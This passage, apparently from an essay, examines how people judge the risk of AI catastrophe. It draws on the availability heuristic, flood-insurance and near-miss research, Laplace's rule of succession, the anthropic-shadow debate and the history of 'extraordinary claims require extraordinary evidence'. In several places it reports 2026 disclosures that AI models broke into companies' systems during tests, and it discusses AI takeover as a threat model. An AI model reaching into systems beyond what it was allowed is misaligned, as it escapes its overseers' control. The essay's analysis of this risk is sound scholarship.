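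Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a candidate's victory then rated it as more likely, although they had no new information and no past case to remember. Carroll regarded this as a form of availability, since an outcome that someone has just pictured is easier to picture again. This matters for AI because people can imagine an AI catastrophe even though one has never happened.

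The last explanation is the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which public repetition makes a danger seem more likely, which leads more people to talk about it and makes it seem more likely still. A cascade can form even if the danger has harmed no one. In the 1970s, scientists who worked on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, raised possible hazards of their own research. A commentator complained that the scariest scenarios then got the widest publicity and that, in much of the debate, people forgot the dangers were hypothetical. A cascade can also form around a danger that turns out to be real, so we can learn little about the size of a risk from finding a cascade around it.

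### The case that people underrate the danger

The best-known argument from availability to extinction is a short one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, wrote that people may tend to underestimate risks of human extinction because humanity has never encountered an extinction event. He meant extinction from any cause, but the reasoning carries over to AI. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar point in PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*: seeing is believing, and nobody will see an extinction until it is too late. Written out for AI, the argument runs:

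1. People estimate a danger from the cases they can recall.
2. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, because there has never been one.
3. So people's estimates of an AI catastrophe are too low.

Yudkowsky draws his main evidence from how people respond to floods. They often refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s, concluded that they didn't worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently experienced. Yudkowsky generalises from this that experience of small hazards makes people discount large ones. By the same reasoning, somebody whose worst experience of AI is a chatbot that invented a reference may expect AI to cause harm only on that scale.

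Pachur's findings give some support to the first premise. If people rely mainly on cases among their own acquaintances and discount the media, almost everyone will recall no deaths caused by AI and should give a low estimate. But Pachur's respondents were estimating yearly deaths from familiar causes. Tversky and Kahneman thought that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to be relevant, people construct a story that leads from the present to the event. They then judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the story is or how hard it was to produce. If no reasonable story occurs to them, they call the event impossible or very unlikely, but one compelling story can make it seem probable.

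On that account, the lack of a past case has very little effect on how people judge the risk. Two neighbours who can't recall any AI catastrophe may still give very different estimates. A man who has never thought about AI beyond his phone's assistant may not see how it could lead to mass death, and answer "practically zero". His neighbour, who has read a detailed account of an engineered pathogen, may answer 20%.

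Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people imagining a conflict underestimate how inventive the opponent will be. A mediocre chess player often discovers new possibilities on switching sides, which suggests that he had missed some of his opponent's options. Someone picturing an AI that tries to seize power might likewise imagine the humans responding cleverly while the AI sticks to its first plan. This would lower her estimate of the risk, separately from any effect of missing examples. The suggestion was speculative even for human opponents, and it is more speculative for AI.

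The second premise is true but incomplete. Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote that a volcanic eruption around 73,000 BC may have nearly wiped out humanity, but nobody remembers it, and it had nothing to do with AI. However, people can also remember things that are not cases. Lichtenstein and colleagues' respondents estimated that smallpox caused dozens of deaths a year in the United States, where it had killed nobody since 1949. Smallpox had killed many people in the past, and nobody can give an estimate below zero, so any error had to be upwards. Still, the absence of current cases did not bring their estimates down to zero.

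The argument also needs some idea of the true risk, because a bias can push estimates down without making them too low. Suppose a woman would say 4% if she could recall an example, but says 2% because she can't. This moves her further from the truth if the true chance is 10%, but closer if it is 0.1%, in which case her answer is still twenty times too high. When asked for a percentage, the graduates surveyed alongside the XPT typically rated extinction by AI as more likely than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters may be wrong, but this gap doesn't support the conclusion that lay estimates are too low.

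Tversky and Kahneman accepted that nobody can know the true probability of a unique event, but they thought that studying how a person reached an estimate could sometimes show whether it was likely to be too high or too low. For an AI catastrophe, that would require knowing what came to the person's mind when they estimated the risk.

### Films, news and incidents

The examples that come to mind when people judge a risk may well come from films. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many people must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching one vividly portrayed on screen. They offered this as an experience readers would recognise and did not test it. If they were right, the availability heuristic predicts that people who have taken in a lot of fiction about murderous machines will overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, because they can easily recall examples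 that never happened.

Fiction might also lower people's estimates of the risk. PauseAI argues that stories have taught people to expect a happy ending, because the machine usually makes a foolish mistake and the hero wins. A viewer then remembers an AI that attacked humanity and failed. A single film could plausibly raise her estimate of the chance of an AI harm event, which requires only fifty deaths, and lower her estimate of the chance of extinction.

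Availability can explain a low estimate of the risk, because people have no real AI catastrophe to recall, and a high one, because they can recall fictional ones. Since it fits either result, the explanation is not much use until somebody measures what people recall. People who think the public is panicking also need this evidence, because attributing a high estimate to *The Terminator* assumes that the respondent was thinking of the film.

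Real incidents are a third source of examples. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The polls described earlier can't show what effect these disclosures had. LEAP's respondents answered before them, and Quinnipiac and Politico polled in September. But the questions differed, and by September Americans had also heard other alarming news about AI.

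Longer trends are only a little more informative. More Americans now name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction than in 2022. Naming a cause unprompted is close to what Tversky and Kahneman meant by availability, so AI has probably become easier to think of. If that alone raised people's fears, concern should have grown fairly widely. In YouGov's figures, it grew among liberals but not among conservatives. The two groups may follow different news, or may recall the same events and draw different conclusions.

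Even a perfectly matched pair of polls, taken just before and just after an incident, could not show how much of a rise in people's risk estimates was bias, because an incident is evidence as well as being easy to recall. Somebody who learns that a model broke into a company's systems has learned something about what models can do and how well their developers contain them, and she may be right to raise her estimate.

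### Isolating availability

None of these polls isolates availability, but an experiment could do so using fiction, because an invented story can make a catastrophe easier to recall without supplying evidence that one is likely. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch one of three short dramas: one in which an AI kills millions, an equally frightening one about a volcanic eruption, and one without any danger. Everyone would then do two tasks, with half the participants doing them in reverse order. In one task, they would list any examples of AI doing great harm that came to mind, real or fictional, while the researchers timed how long they took to think of the first. In the other, they would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and, for comparison, of an unrelated disaster.

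If dread drives the estimates, the volcano drama should raise the figure for AI as well. If availability drives them, only the AI drama should raise it, and mostly among people who thought of an example sooner because of the drama. The researchers could ask again a month later, when the drama would be harder to recall and its effect should have shrunk. They should ask for the estimates both as percentages and as "1 in X", because the two formats produced very different answers in the XPT's survey. To test the argument that people underrate AI catastrophe, they could also compare, among people who saw no AI drama, those who listed no examples with those who listed several. If the argument is right, those who listed none should give lower estimates, although the two groups may differ in other ways too.

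A second experiment could copy Schwarz and colleagues by asking some people for two ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe and others for ten. If people judge the risk by how easily examples come to mind, those who struggle to reach ten should give lower estimates, but they should give higher ones if people judge by the examples themselves, since they will have just thought of more.

By the usual rule of thumb, this version would need roughly 100 participants in each group to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about the size that Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected results suggest. Replication Index's reanalysis puts the typical effect at no more than about 0.04, which would take roughly 10,000 participants in each group to detect.

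## What a record without a catastrophe teaches, and what it proves

A person who can't recall an AI catastrophe still has experience of AI. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has had about a thousand uneventful days with it, and may take them as a sign that the technology is safe. Psychologists have measured how strongly such experience affects people's choices, but how strongly it should affect them is a separate and partly mathematical question.

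### Rare events, read about and lived with

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably seen few or no seizures. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggested that such differences in experience might explain why doctors and patients disagree about risks, and tested the idea with small gambles.

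They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed them one outcome drawn at random, and they could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. These are the results for three of the six pairs:

| The gamble and its alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after pressing buttons |
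|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points, or 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or losing 3 points for certain | 36% | 72% |

Students who read the odds tended to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while students who pressed buttons chose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. In the last row, which most resembles a disaster, most students who read about the large loss accepted a small, certain loss to avoid it, while most who learned by pressing buttons took the risk.

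One cause is that people stop looking too soon. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, and someone who presses seven times will miss a 10% event nearly half the time. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its true probability would predict went on to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. The students also gave more weight to recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues therefore expected people to neglect rare events in their choices even when they could state the probabilities correctly. Someone who behaves as if complacent may still give a pollster an accurate estimate.

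The gap has held up better than the ease-of-retrieval effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, which is much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and by one measure it almost vanished when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause. When people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome about a third of the time. But a gap remained even when researchers matched what people saw to the true odds.

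AI mixes the two conditions, because people use it themselves but know about the catastrophe only from what others have told them. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied a similar mixture. Their participants chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning about the loss before they began, while the rest read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the start.

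In one version of the experiment, any loss would appear only at the end, so everybody saw the same unbroken run of good results. Some people read the warning at the start and others read it halfway through, so both groups had the same information during the last 50 choices. In those choices, the first group pressed the risky button 46% of the time and the second group pressed it 71% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which the facts arrive should make no difference. Barron and colleagues estimated that habit accounted for at most 30% of the effect, and that people gave less weight to a warning that came after safe experience. The risky button paid slightly more on average, so pressing it wasn't a mistake in itself.

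They point to a similar pattern in medicine. When American regulators put a severe warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among people who already took it. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The laboratory samples were also small, with 46 people in the version just described. If the effect carries over to AI, people who used chatbots for years before hearing a serious argument about catastrophe would react to it less than people who heard the argument first. Nobody appears to have tested this, and films had warned most users about dangerous machines long before they used a chatbot.

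The comparison with AI also fails because everyday chatbot requests don't test the risk of catastrophe. Each press of the risky button carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of the loss, so each safe press was a little evidence about that risk. A woman who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe runs no appreciable risk of setting off a pathogen or a takeover. After a thousand uneventful days she has learned a good deal about the chatbot's recipes, but almost nothing about the chance of catastrophe. She also lacks the stated odds that the participants had, because the people who warn her about AI disagree on the number.

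The same effects appear over years in flood insurance, where people are spending their own money. American homeowners can consult public flood maps and, in most places, decades of records, so one more flood should teach them little. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared flood insurance before and after 643 large floods. The share of people with insurance rose by about 9% in flooded communities, then declined, and after nine years he could no longer detect any effect. In *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) used better estimates of who had bought insurance voluntarily and found a 7% rise that was gone after five years.

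Residents may have forgotten the flood, or moved away and sold to people who had not experienced one. Gallagher found some evidence for the second explanation, since insurance fell back faster where the population was growing. In either case, communities had less insurance after a long period without a flood, although the risk had stayed much the same.

Communities that escaped the flood but shared a local television market with its victims also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. It occurred whether or not their flood histories were similar, so people were probably responding to the news more than to what it implied about their own homes. A distant AI disaster could presumably frighten people in the same way, and the fear might fade within a decade.

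### Near misses

Sometimes luck is the only reason a record contains no catastrophe. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space project whose decisions led to success, to failure or to a near miss, where chance prevented a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't, because the situation felt safer to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. As with the button-pressing students, a survey that asked only for a percentage could have missed the change.

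*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who read about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance in a hypothetical choice, including people with a special interest in natural disasters. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of Florida residents taken as the hurricane approached in 2019 and repeated with 255 of them months after it had missed the state. Their worry had fallen, but that proves little, since anyone would worry less once a hurricane has gone.

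A near miss can also alarm people, depending on how they see it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the defences held, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People who see a near miss as vulnerable are more likely to take precautions. But in *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire*, residents thought the danger lower after a fire had passed them by, yet planned more precautions than before.

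Two people who know the same facts, including that no catastrophe has happened, can draw different conclusions from the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. One hears that the companies found the problem and admitted it, and concludes that the safeguards work. The other hears that a model got in where nobody wanted it, and wonders what a more capable model would have done there. Which of them is right depends on how close the incidents came to serious harm, and they are unlikely to learn that from a headline.

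### Counting the clean years

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude if it hasn't happened yet. His rule of succession starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is:

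m / (n + m + 1)

The formula comes from averaging over all values of p, the yearly chance of an event. For a given p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this is 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + m clean years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that a record already clean for n years stays clean for m more. The chance of at least one event in those m years is 1 minus that, or m/(n + m + 1).

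From the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, so m is 74. The value of n depends on when one starts to count:

| Start of the count | Clean years (n) | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first modern humans | 300,000 | 74/300,075, or about 0.025% |
| 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field of AI its name | 70 | 74/145, or 51% |
| 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 4 | 74/79, or 94% |

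All three figures use the same formula and the same absence of catastrophes, but the highest is nearly 4,000 times the lowest because their starting dates differ. The formula cannot determine the right starting date, so none of these figures is a forecast.

Each date has a problem. Counting from the first humans treats years before AI existed as evidence about its risk. In 1956, some computer programs could prove theorems in logic, but none could have killed a tenth of humanity. Starting in 2022 leaves only four years, which is too short a record to change a starting assumption much.

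That assumption is extreme. Before seeing any evidence, someone who accepted the uniform prior would have put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% in the first year and 99% within 74 years. Most of the 94% therefore comes from the prior. Another prior that statisticians commonly use lowers the 51% to about 30%, though which prior suits AI is disputed.

Laplace used his rule to work out the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Knowing how something works can also make us less confident than its record alone would justify. An engineer may calculate that a bridge will collapse under a goods train even though it has carried cars without trouble for fifty years.

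A record without a catastrophe helps more to rule out high risks than to tell low ones apart. Suppose one person thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and another thinks it is 0.01%. These estimates imply a 52% and a 0.7% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Seventy years without one would have a 49% chance of happening at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower, a likelihood ratio of only 2. An onlooker who began by finding both estimates equally plausible should now give the higher one a 33% chance of being right. If she thinks only the four years since 2022 count, she should give it 49%, barely less than the 50% she started with. A yearly risk of 20%, however, would produce 70 years without a catastrophe only about once in six million tries.

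A lay person who says "they've been warning us for years and nothing has happened" has a fair reply to anyone who thought a catastrophe was likely in every year since 1956, but almost none to someone who puts the risk at 1% a year or thinks the danger has barely begun.

### When the odds don't stay the same

Laplace's rule holds only if the yearly chance is constant, and few people who fear an AI catastrophe think it is. A chatbot in 2022 could write text for a person to read, while the models that entered companies' systems in 2026 were acting on computers themselves. If more capable systems are more dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe was lower in the early years of the record.

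If the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 in 2023 and doubles every two years, the chance of getting from 2023 through 2026 without one would be more than 99.9%, almost the same as if AI posed no danger. By 2043 the yearly chance would be about 10%. No one could tell these two cases apart today by counting years without a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks one of them more likely needs other evidence, such as how the systems behave in tests. The doubling is invented for illustration, and the risk could equally fall as developers learn to control what they build.

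Yudkowsky describes an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 otherwise. It looks profitable for a long time, but on average it loses about $10 each time. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, used a model built on past prices that were accurate but came from calmer markets. In 1998, markets moved in ways the model had given a negligible probability, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

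Protection against small disasters can also make the rare large ones worse. Dams and levees prevent the small, regular floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. According to research that Yudkowsky cites, the rare flood that gets through then does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises. Similarly, if an AI company fixes every minor fault, its customers might trust the system with more important work. The next accident would then do more harm, and customers would have had fewer earlier ones to learn from.

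### Survivors looking back

Nobody can look back on the extinction of humanity, so everyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of extinction from history will therefore underestimate it.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcano that had a 50% chance of erupting during a million years of human evolution, with a 10% chance that humans would survive the eruption. Among 1,000 planets with those odds, the eruption would happen on 500 and leave survivors on 50. The 500 planets without an eruption would also still have people, making 550 inhabited planets in total. Only 50 of those, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, so people who took 9% for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows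 as the eruption becomes deadlier, and if nobody could survive it, no inhabited planet would have one in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events of that kind.

They were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and exploding stars, although they list AI among the threats to humanity. Applied to AI, the argument would be that our survival so far is no reassurance, because nobody could have observed anything else.

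Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that deadly disasters are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so the frequency people observe over a long enough record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

He compares two fishing trips. In both, Sarah's net has six-inch holes and she catches only big fish. If she picked up any old net, she learns nothing about small fish from her catch. But if someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the six-inch holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what she should believe. Her conclusion should depend on whether the net's existence,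 or the survivor's, was more likely under one theory than the other.

Suppose another thousand planets develop AI. If AI is very dangerous, it ends life on 900 of them, and if it is fairly safe, on 10. Every surviving civilisation has a clean record in either case, but any given planet has a 99% chance of surviving if AI is fairly safe and a 10% chance if it is very dangerous. People who started with even odds between the two cases and find their own planet intact should end up about 91% confident that AI is fairly safe.

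Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that some observers survive whether the risk is high or low, so the mere existence of observers favours neither theory. Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument in 2005. They said that four billion years of life on Earth couldn't rule out, with 99% confidence, that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years, because observers would always find themselves in a region that had survived. Thomas's principle is that people should use all the evidence they have. They know that this planet survived, which is more specific than knowing that some planet did. That seems the better rule, since people don't ordinarily ignore the more specific of two facts. For example, a man who survives a risky operation has learned something about the surgeon, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

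This dispute has limited relevance to lay judgements of AI, because the anthropic shadow hides only events that leave no survivors. People would remember a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and the news would quickly report an AI harm event that killed fifty people, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence about how likely they are. Even if Thomas is entirely right about extinction, his conclusion depends on a long record under steady conditions, while the record for powerful AI covers only a few years in which the systems kept changing.

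For asteroids, researchers can also get around the problem. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article sceptical of such estimates, describes how Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to calculate a chance of about 1 in 300 million that an extinction-level asteroid strikes within a century. Ćirković and colleagues suggest another method, counting small craters and extrapolating to large ones. We have no other planet's record of AI disasters to use as Salotti used the Moon's. Researchers could try extrapolating from small AI incidents, but this works only if big disasters are larger versions of small ones, as they are with asteroids. A chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine and an AI's attempt to seize power may have little in common, so we might learn nothing about the second from a thousand examples of the first.

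### Failed prophecies and lessons learned

People who find the clean record reassuring have better arguments than the number of years without a catastrophe. One is that past predictions of disaster have often been wrong. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, and food production grew faster than the population. AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the program that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

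Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine is more informative than a failed prediction of human extinction, because billions of people would have survived the famine he described and seen that he was right. No one would survive to see a prediction of extinction come true, so any such prediction that people are alive to check must have been wrong.

Laplace's rule can put a rough number on the argument. Suppose that none of 30 serious warnings of mass death from a new technology or trend came true. If each warning counts as one trial, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 32 chance of coming true, or about 3%. This is a reason to discount a warning made without evidence, but 3% is still higher than the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

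The count also depends on who draws up the list. Someone who collects famous failures will leave out the warnings that proved right. Epidemiologists said for years that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, and one killed millions of people from 2020. Other warnings are hard to classify. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong, but governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the repairs may have prevented the failures.

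That example leads to the stronger argument, that societies adapt. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built later jets differently. If AI causes small harms before large ones, people will have a chance to respond, and the risk in later years will be lower than someone would predict by scaling up today's dangers to match future capabilities and assuming that nobody responds.

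Adaptation requires that early harm is visible and that people draw the right lesson from it in time. Research on near misses gives some reason to doubt that they will. NASA staff rated a lucky manager almost as highly as a good one, and homeowners' interest in insurance faded within a decade of a flood. The rubber seals that caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986 had shown signs of trouble beforehand. Yudkowsky points out that heeding those signs would have meant heeding every other warning that looked equally serious at the time, which takes far more resources than it seems to in hindsight.

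The argument from the history of adaptation is weakest for a sudden loss of control, because the first large failure might also remove people's ability to correct it. It is stronger for accidents in hospitals, power grids or banks, which would probably happen one at a time and leave people able to investigate them. Someone could reasonably use this history to lower her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe built up from many such accidents, but barely change her estimate for a takeover.

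## What "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means

People who doubt warnings about AI often answer them with the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." This argument depends on what "extraordinary" means, and writers have used the word in several ways over the past three centuries. It doesn't depend on how many years have passed without a catastrophe.

### From miracles to flying saucers

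The idea comes from arguments about religion. The earliest version that O'Toole lists in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (2021) dates from 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters would require "a very extraordinary proof". The most influential treatment is *Of Miracles* (1748), by the philosopher David Hume.

Hume asked how far to trust people who say they have witnessed a miracle. He started from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust witnesses because experience has taught us that they are usually right. But experience also teaches us how often the thing they describe happens, so when a report is strange, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of such events. A miracle, such as a dead man returning to life, breaks a law of nature, and all our experience counts against it. Hume concluded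 that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

Hume treated events that are merely strange more leniently than miracles. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts of frost he heard, and Hume thought he had reasoned well, because ice was unlike anything the prince knew. But the prince had never seen water in a cold climate, so his experience didn't contradict the story, and strong testimony should have persuaded him. His case also shows that reasonable disbelief can be mistaken.

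Laplace put the idea into numbers with an urn of 1,000 numbered balls and a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten. If the witness says that number 79 came out, the chance that he is right is 90%, even though that number had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn. A liar could name any other number, so he would rarely choose 79. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says that the white ball came out, the chance that he is right is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%. Anyone who lies about a black ball has to say "white", so false reports of a white ball greatly outnumber true ones.

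The two draws were equally improbable, but Laplace called only the white ball extraordinary. He sorted possible outcomes into classes and reserved the word for classes with very few members.

The modern wording dates from the 1970s. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes a letter that the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote to a parapsychology journal in 1975: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." Truzzi compared a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands with one who reports seeing two men floating in the air. Scientists would want more evidence from the second witness, because believing him would mean revising much of their understanding of nature.

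O'Toole dates the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, with "evidence" in place of "proof", to 1977. Sagan made it famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), where he discussed levitation, alien spacecraft and the idea that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. He never defined "extraordinary", which Deming complains about in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016). But Sagan did not mean the maxim to end discussion. He thought scientists' opposition to novelty was as much of a problem as the public's gullibility.

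The maxim also appears in a 1911 book defending spirit photography, according to Skepticblog. The book's author went on to offer what he considered extraordinary evidence. He and his critics could accept the maxim and still disagree about the photographs.

### The maxim in odds

The Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends the maxim by interpreting it through Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. On this reading, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio.

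Suppose a claim starts at one in a million, which is odds of 1 to 999,999. Raising it to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, takes a likelihood ratio of 999,999/99, or about 10,000. Raising a claim from 1% to 10% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 9, which takes a ratio of only 11. The table gives the ratio for several starting points:

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
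|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,101 | 111,111 | 999,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 1,111 | 9,999 |
| 1% | – | 11 | 99 |
| 10% | – | – | 9 |

Evidence with a ratio of 11 would make the 1% claim a serious possibility but raise the one-in-a-million claim only to about 11 in a million. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach very different conclusions because they started from different priors.

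High likelihood ratios are common and often easy to obtain. *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who says "I can juggle". Few people can juggle, but few who can't would claim they can, so most listeners rightly believe the speaker at once.

Even dramatic evidence can have a likelihood ratio of 1. The NESS, a sceptics' blog, gives the example of a spouse who comes home with a dented car and some blood and brown hair on the fender. Most people would accept this as evidence that the car hit a deer, but not that it hit Bigfoot. The dent is strong evidence that the car hit some large animal, but if a deer and Bigfoot would leave the same traces, it doesn't change the odds between them.

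A high ratio can also come from several modest pieces of evidence. Four pieces with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 10,000, enough to raise a claim's probability from one in a million to about 1%. The ratios multiply only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the others are. If four newspapers report the same event but three copied the fourth, the combined ratio is still 10, and the probability rises only to one in 100,000.

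Laplace worked out an example with two witnesses, one truthful 90% of the time and the other 70%. Both say that somebody drew number 2 from an urn of 100 numbers. If they haven't conferred, the chance that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080, because two liars would seldom choose the same wrong number. If the less truthful witness just repeats what the other says, the chance falls to 90%.

The philosopher William Lane Craig, quoted in *Part 2* of The Secular Frontier's series, calls the maxim "demonstrably false". He argues that if we only weighed an event's improbability against a witness's reliability, we would have to doubt many things that everyone accepts. Laplace's example of the number 79 supports him on that point, since a fairly reliable witness was enough to establish a 1 in 1,000 event. But the objection doesn't apply to the Bayesian form of the maxim, because the likelihood ratio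 already takes into account how probable the report would be if the event hadn't happened.

### Four meanings of "extraordinary"

People may call a claim extraordinary because it is improbable given what they know, because it is unfamiliar, because it contradicts a well-tested theory, or because it would matter enormously if true. Only the first of these is what having a low prior probability means. The other three can be reasons to assign a low prior, and how good each reason is depends on the case.

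A lottery win is improbable, but it is familiar and contradicts no theory. Suppose one ticket in 10 million wins the jackpot, and a neighbour says that hers did. If winners nearly always announce it, and one loser in 100,000 says the same as a joke or after misreading the ticket, her announcement is about 100,000 times as likely if she won as if she lost. That raises the probability that she won to only about 1%. If the lottery company then confirms the win by phone, and is 10,000 times as likely to do so if she won as if she lost, the probability rises to about 99%. Ordinary kinds of evidence, such as a phone call, can therefore be strong enough to support a very improbable claim.

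Unfamiliarity is a much weaker guide to how much evidence a claim needs. Dangerous Idea's *McGrew on Evidence* (2011) gives the example of a claim that Aunt Matilda won a game of Scrabble on Thursday night with 438 points while drinking mint tea. Perhaps nobody has ever done exactly that before, since almost any event is unprecedented when described in enough detail. Her word is still enough, because someone inventing a story would be unlikely to choose those details.

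People also differ in which claims seem unfamiliar to them. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), Richard Shiffrin, who was not an expert on animal minds, recalls being sceptical when he read that honeybees can do arithmetic. His co-author Jonathon Crystal listed earlier experiments in which bees had responded to number and learned the concepts of "same" and "different". Someone who knew those results had reason to give the claim a higher prior probability.

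The history of meteorites is similar. In the late eighteenth century, many European scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folk tales, although no well-tested law of physics ruled out such falls. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated and found that people in scattered villages described the same explosion, and that the stones resembled one another but not the local rock. One villager's story or one odd stone would have persuaded few scholars, but Biot's evidence, which came from many largely independent sources, persuaded most.

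Conflict with a well-tested theory is a better reason for a low prior, because the observations that support the theory also count against the claim. In his 1978 article *On the Extraordinary*, Truzzi complained that scientists often confuse this conflict with their own surprise. He thought many of them found telepathy more reasonable than Bigfoot, although discovering an unknown ape would require changing zoology far less than telepathy would require changing psychology.

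He also recommended judging an event separately from its proposed explanation. Continental drift shows why. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because no known force could push a continent through the solid ocean floor. This was a strong objection to Wegener's mechanism but a weaker one to the movement itself, which might have had another cause. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that it was spreading, and most geologists accepted that the continents move.

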